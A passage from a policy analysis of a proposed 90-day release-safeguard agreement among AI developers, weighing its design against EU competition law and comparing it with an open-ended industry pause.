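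Any developer should be able to join on the same terms, for reasons of both safety and competition law. Developers that don't join would have no obligations under the commitments. ClientEarth's *Self-regulation measures under the Ecodesign Directive* makes the same point about manufacturers outside EU voluntary agreements on energy-using products. The signatories must not try to make outside developers comply by pressing customers or cloud providers to boycott them.

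The agreed safeguards should be a minimum. A company that wants to wait 120 days, or block attacks the standard test does not cover, must be free to do so and to advertise it. Otherwise the agreement would suppress the competition on safety that Schinkel fears losing.

Prices, customers, research budgets and launch dates do not belong in the agreement. Customers are the hardest of these to leave out, because some laboratories have a good reason to use a model that is dangerous in other hands. Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines, a ban on distributors selling to certain users may fall outside Article 101(1) if the product's dangers make the ban objectively necessary. A company could rely on this when it allows its own resellers to sell only to approved laboratories. A list of approved laboratories drawn up jointly by rivals would be much harder to defend, because the rivals would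 be agreeing which customers they would all serve and which they would all refuse.

The agreement also needs consequences for a breach. BEUC (2010), the European consumers' organization, wanted every voluntary agreement to have clear rules on non-compliance, along with independent governance, large market coverage and effective inspection. The penalty only needs to be large enough to supply the deterrence that fines, reputation and customers do not. In the two-company game, if those pressures were worth 0.7 to each company, the expected penalty would have to exceed only 0.3. Paying it into a fund for safety research would give rivals less reason to accuse one another. Hiding a test result should leave a company worse off than reporting a bad one, because the arrangement depends on honest results.

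### Ninety days compared with an open-ended pause

| | 90-day safeguard condition | Open-ended pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model crosses a defined threshold | General concern about the pace of progress |
| Who stops | The company with that model | Every signatory |
| What stops | Release | Release, and perhaps training |
| When it ends | When the safeguards pass, or on day 90 | When the signatories agree that it is safe |
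| What the companies must prove | That the safeguards take longer than they would wait alone | That nothing shorter or narrower would work at any point in the pause |

OpenAI's release of Astra shows the practical difference, although the risk there was cyberattacks, not pathogens. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first public warning. If the safeguards had passed the agreed test by then, the 90-day condition would have added no delay. A fixed wait of 90 days would have kept the model off the market for another 63 days with its safeguards already working. Under an open-ended pause, OpenAI's competitors would have had a say in when it could sell its product, and a commercial reason to prolong the pause.

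The obvious weakness of the 90-day condition is that a company could release a model on day 91 with safeguards that still fail. The law would still apply and the AI Office could restrict the model, but a skeptical judge will ask why it could not do so on day one. The companies' best answer is that a regulator with 40 safety staff needs time to examine a new model, and the contract keeps the model off the market in the meantime. On that reasoning, the 90-day wait temporarily supports public enforcement, so the companies would have to shorten it if the AI Office became able to decide in 30 days. They could allow one extension when the evaluator finds that a specific safeguard is nearly ready, but automatic renewals would turn the condition into an open-ended pause.

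The companies would also have to show that they need the full 90 days. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by six weeks on its own. It is uncertain whether companies would wait equally long to release a finished model, because it can start earning money at once. If they would, the contract would add at most 48 days, and nothing if adequate safeguards took a month. To justify those 48 days, the companies would need engineering records that show how long the safeguards take and business records that show when they would have stopped waiting without the contract.
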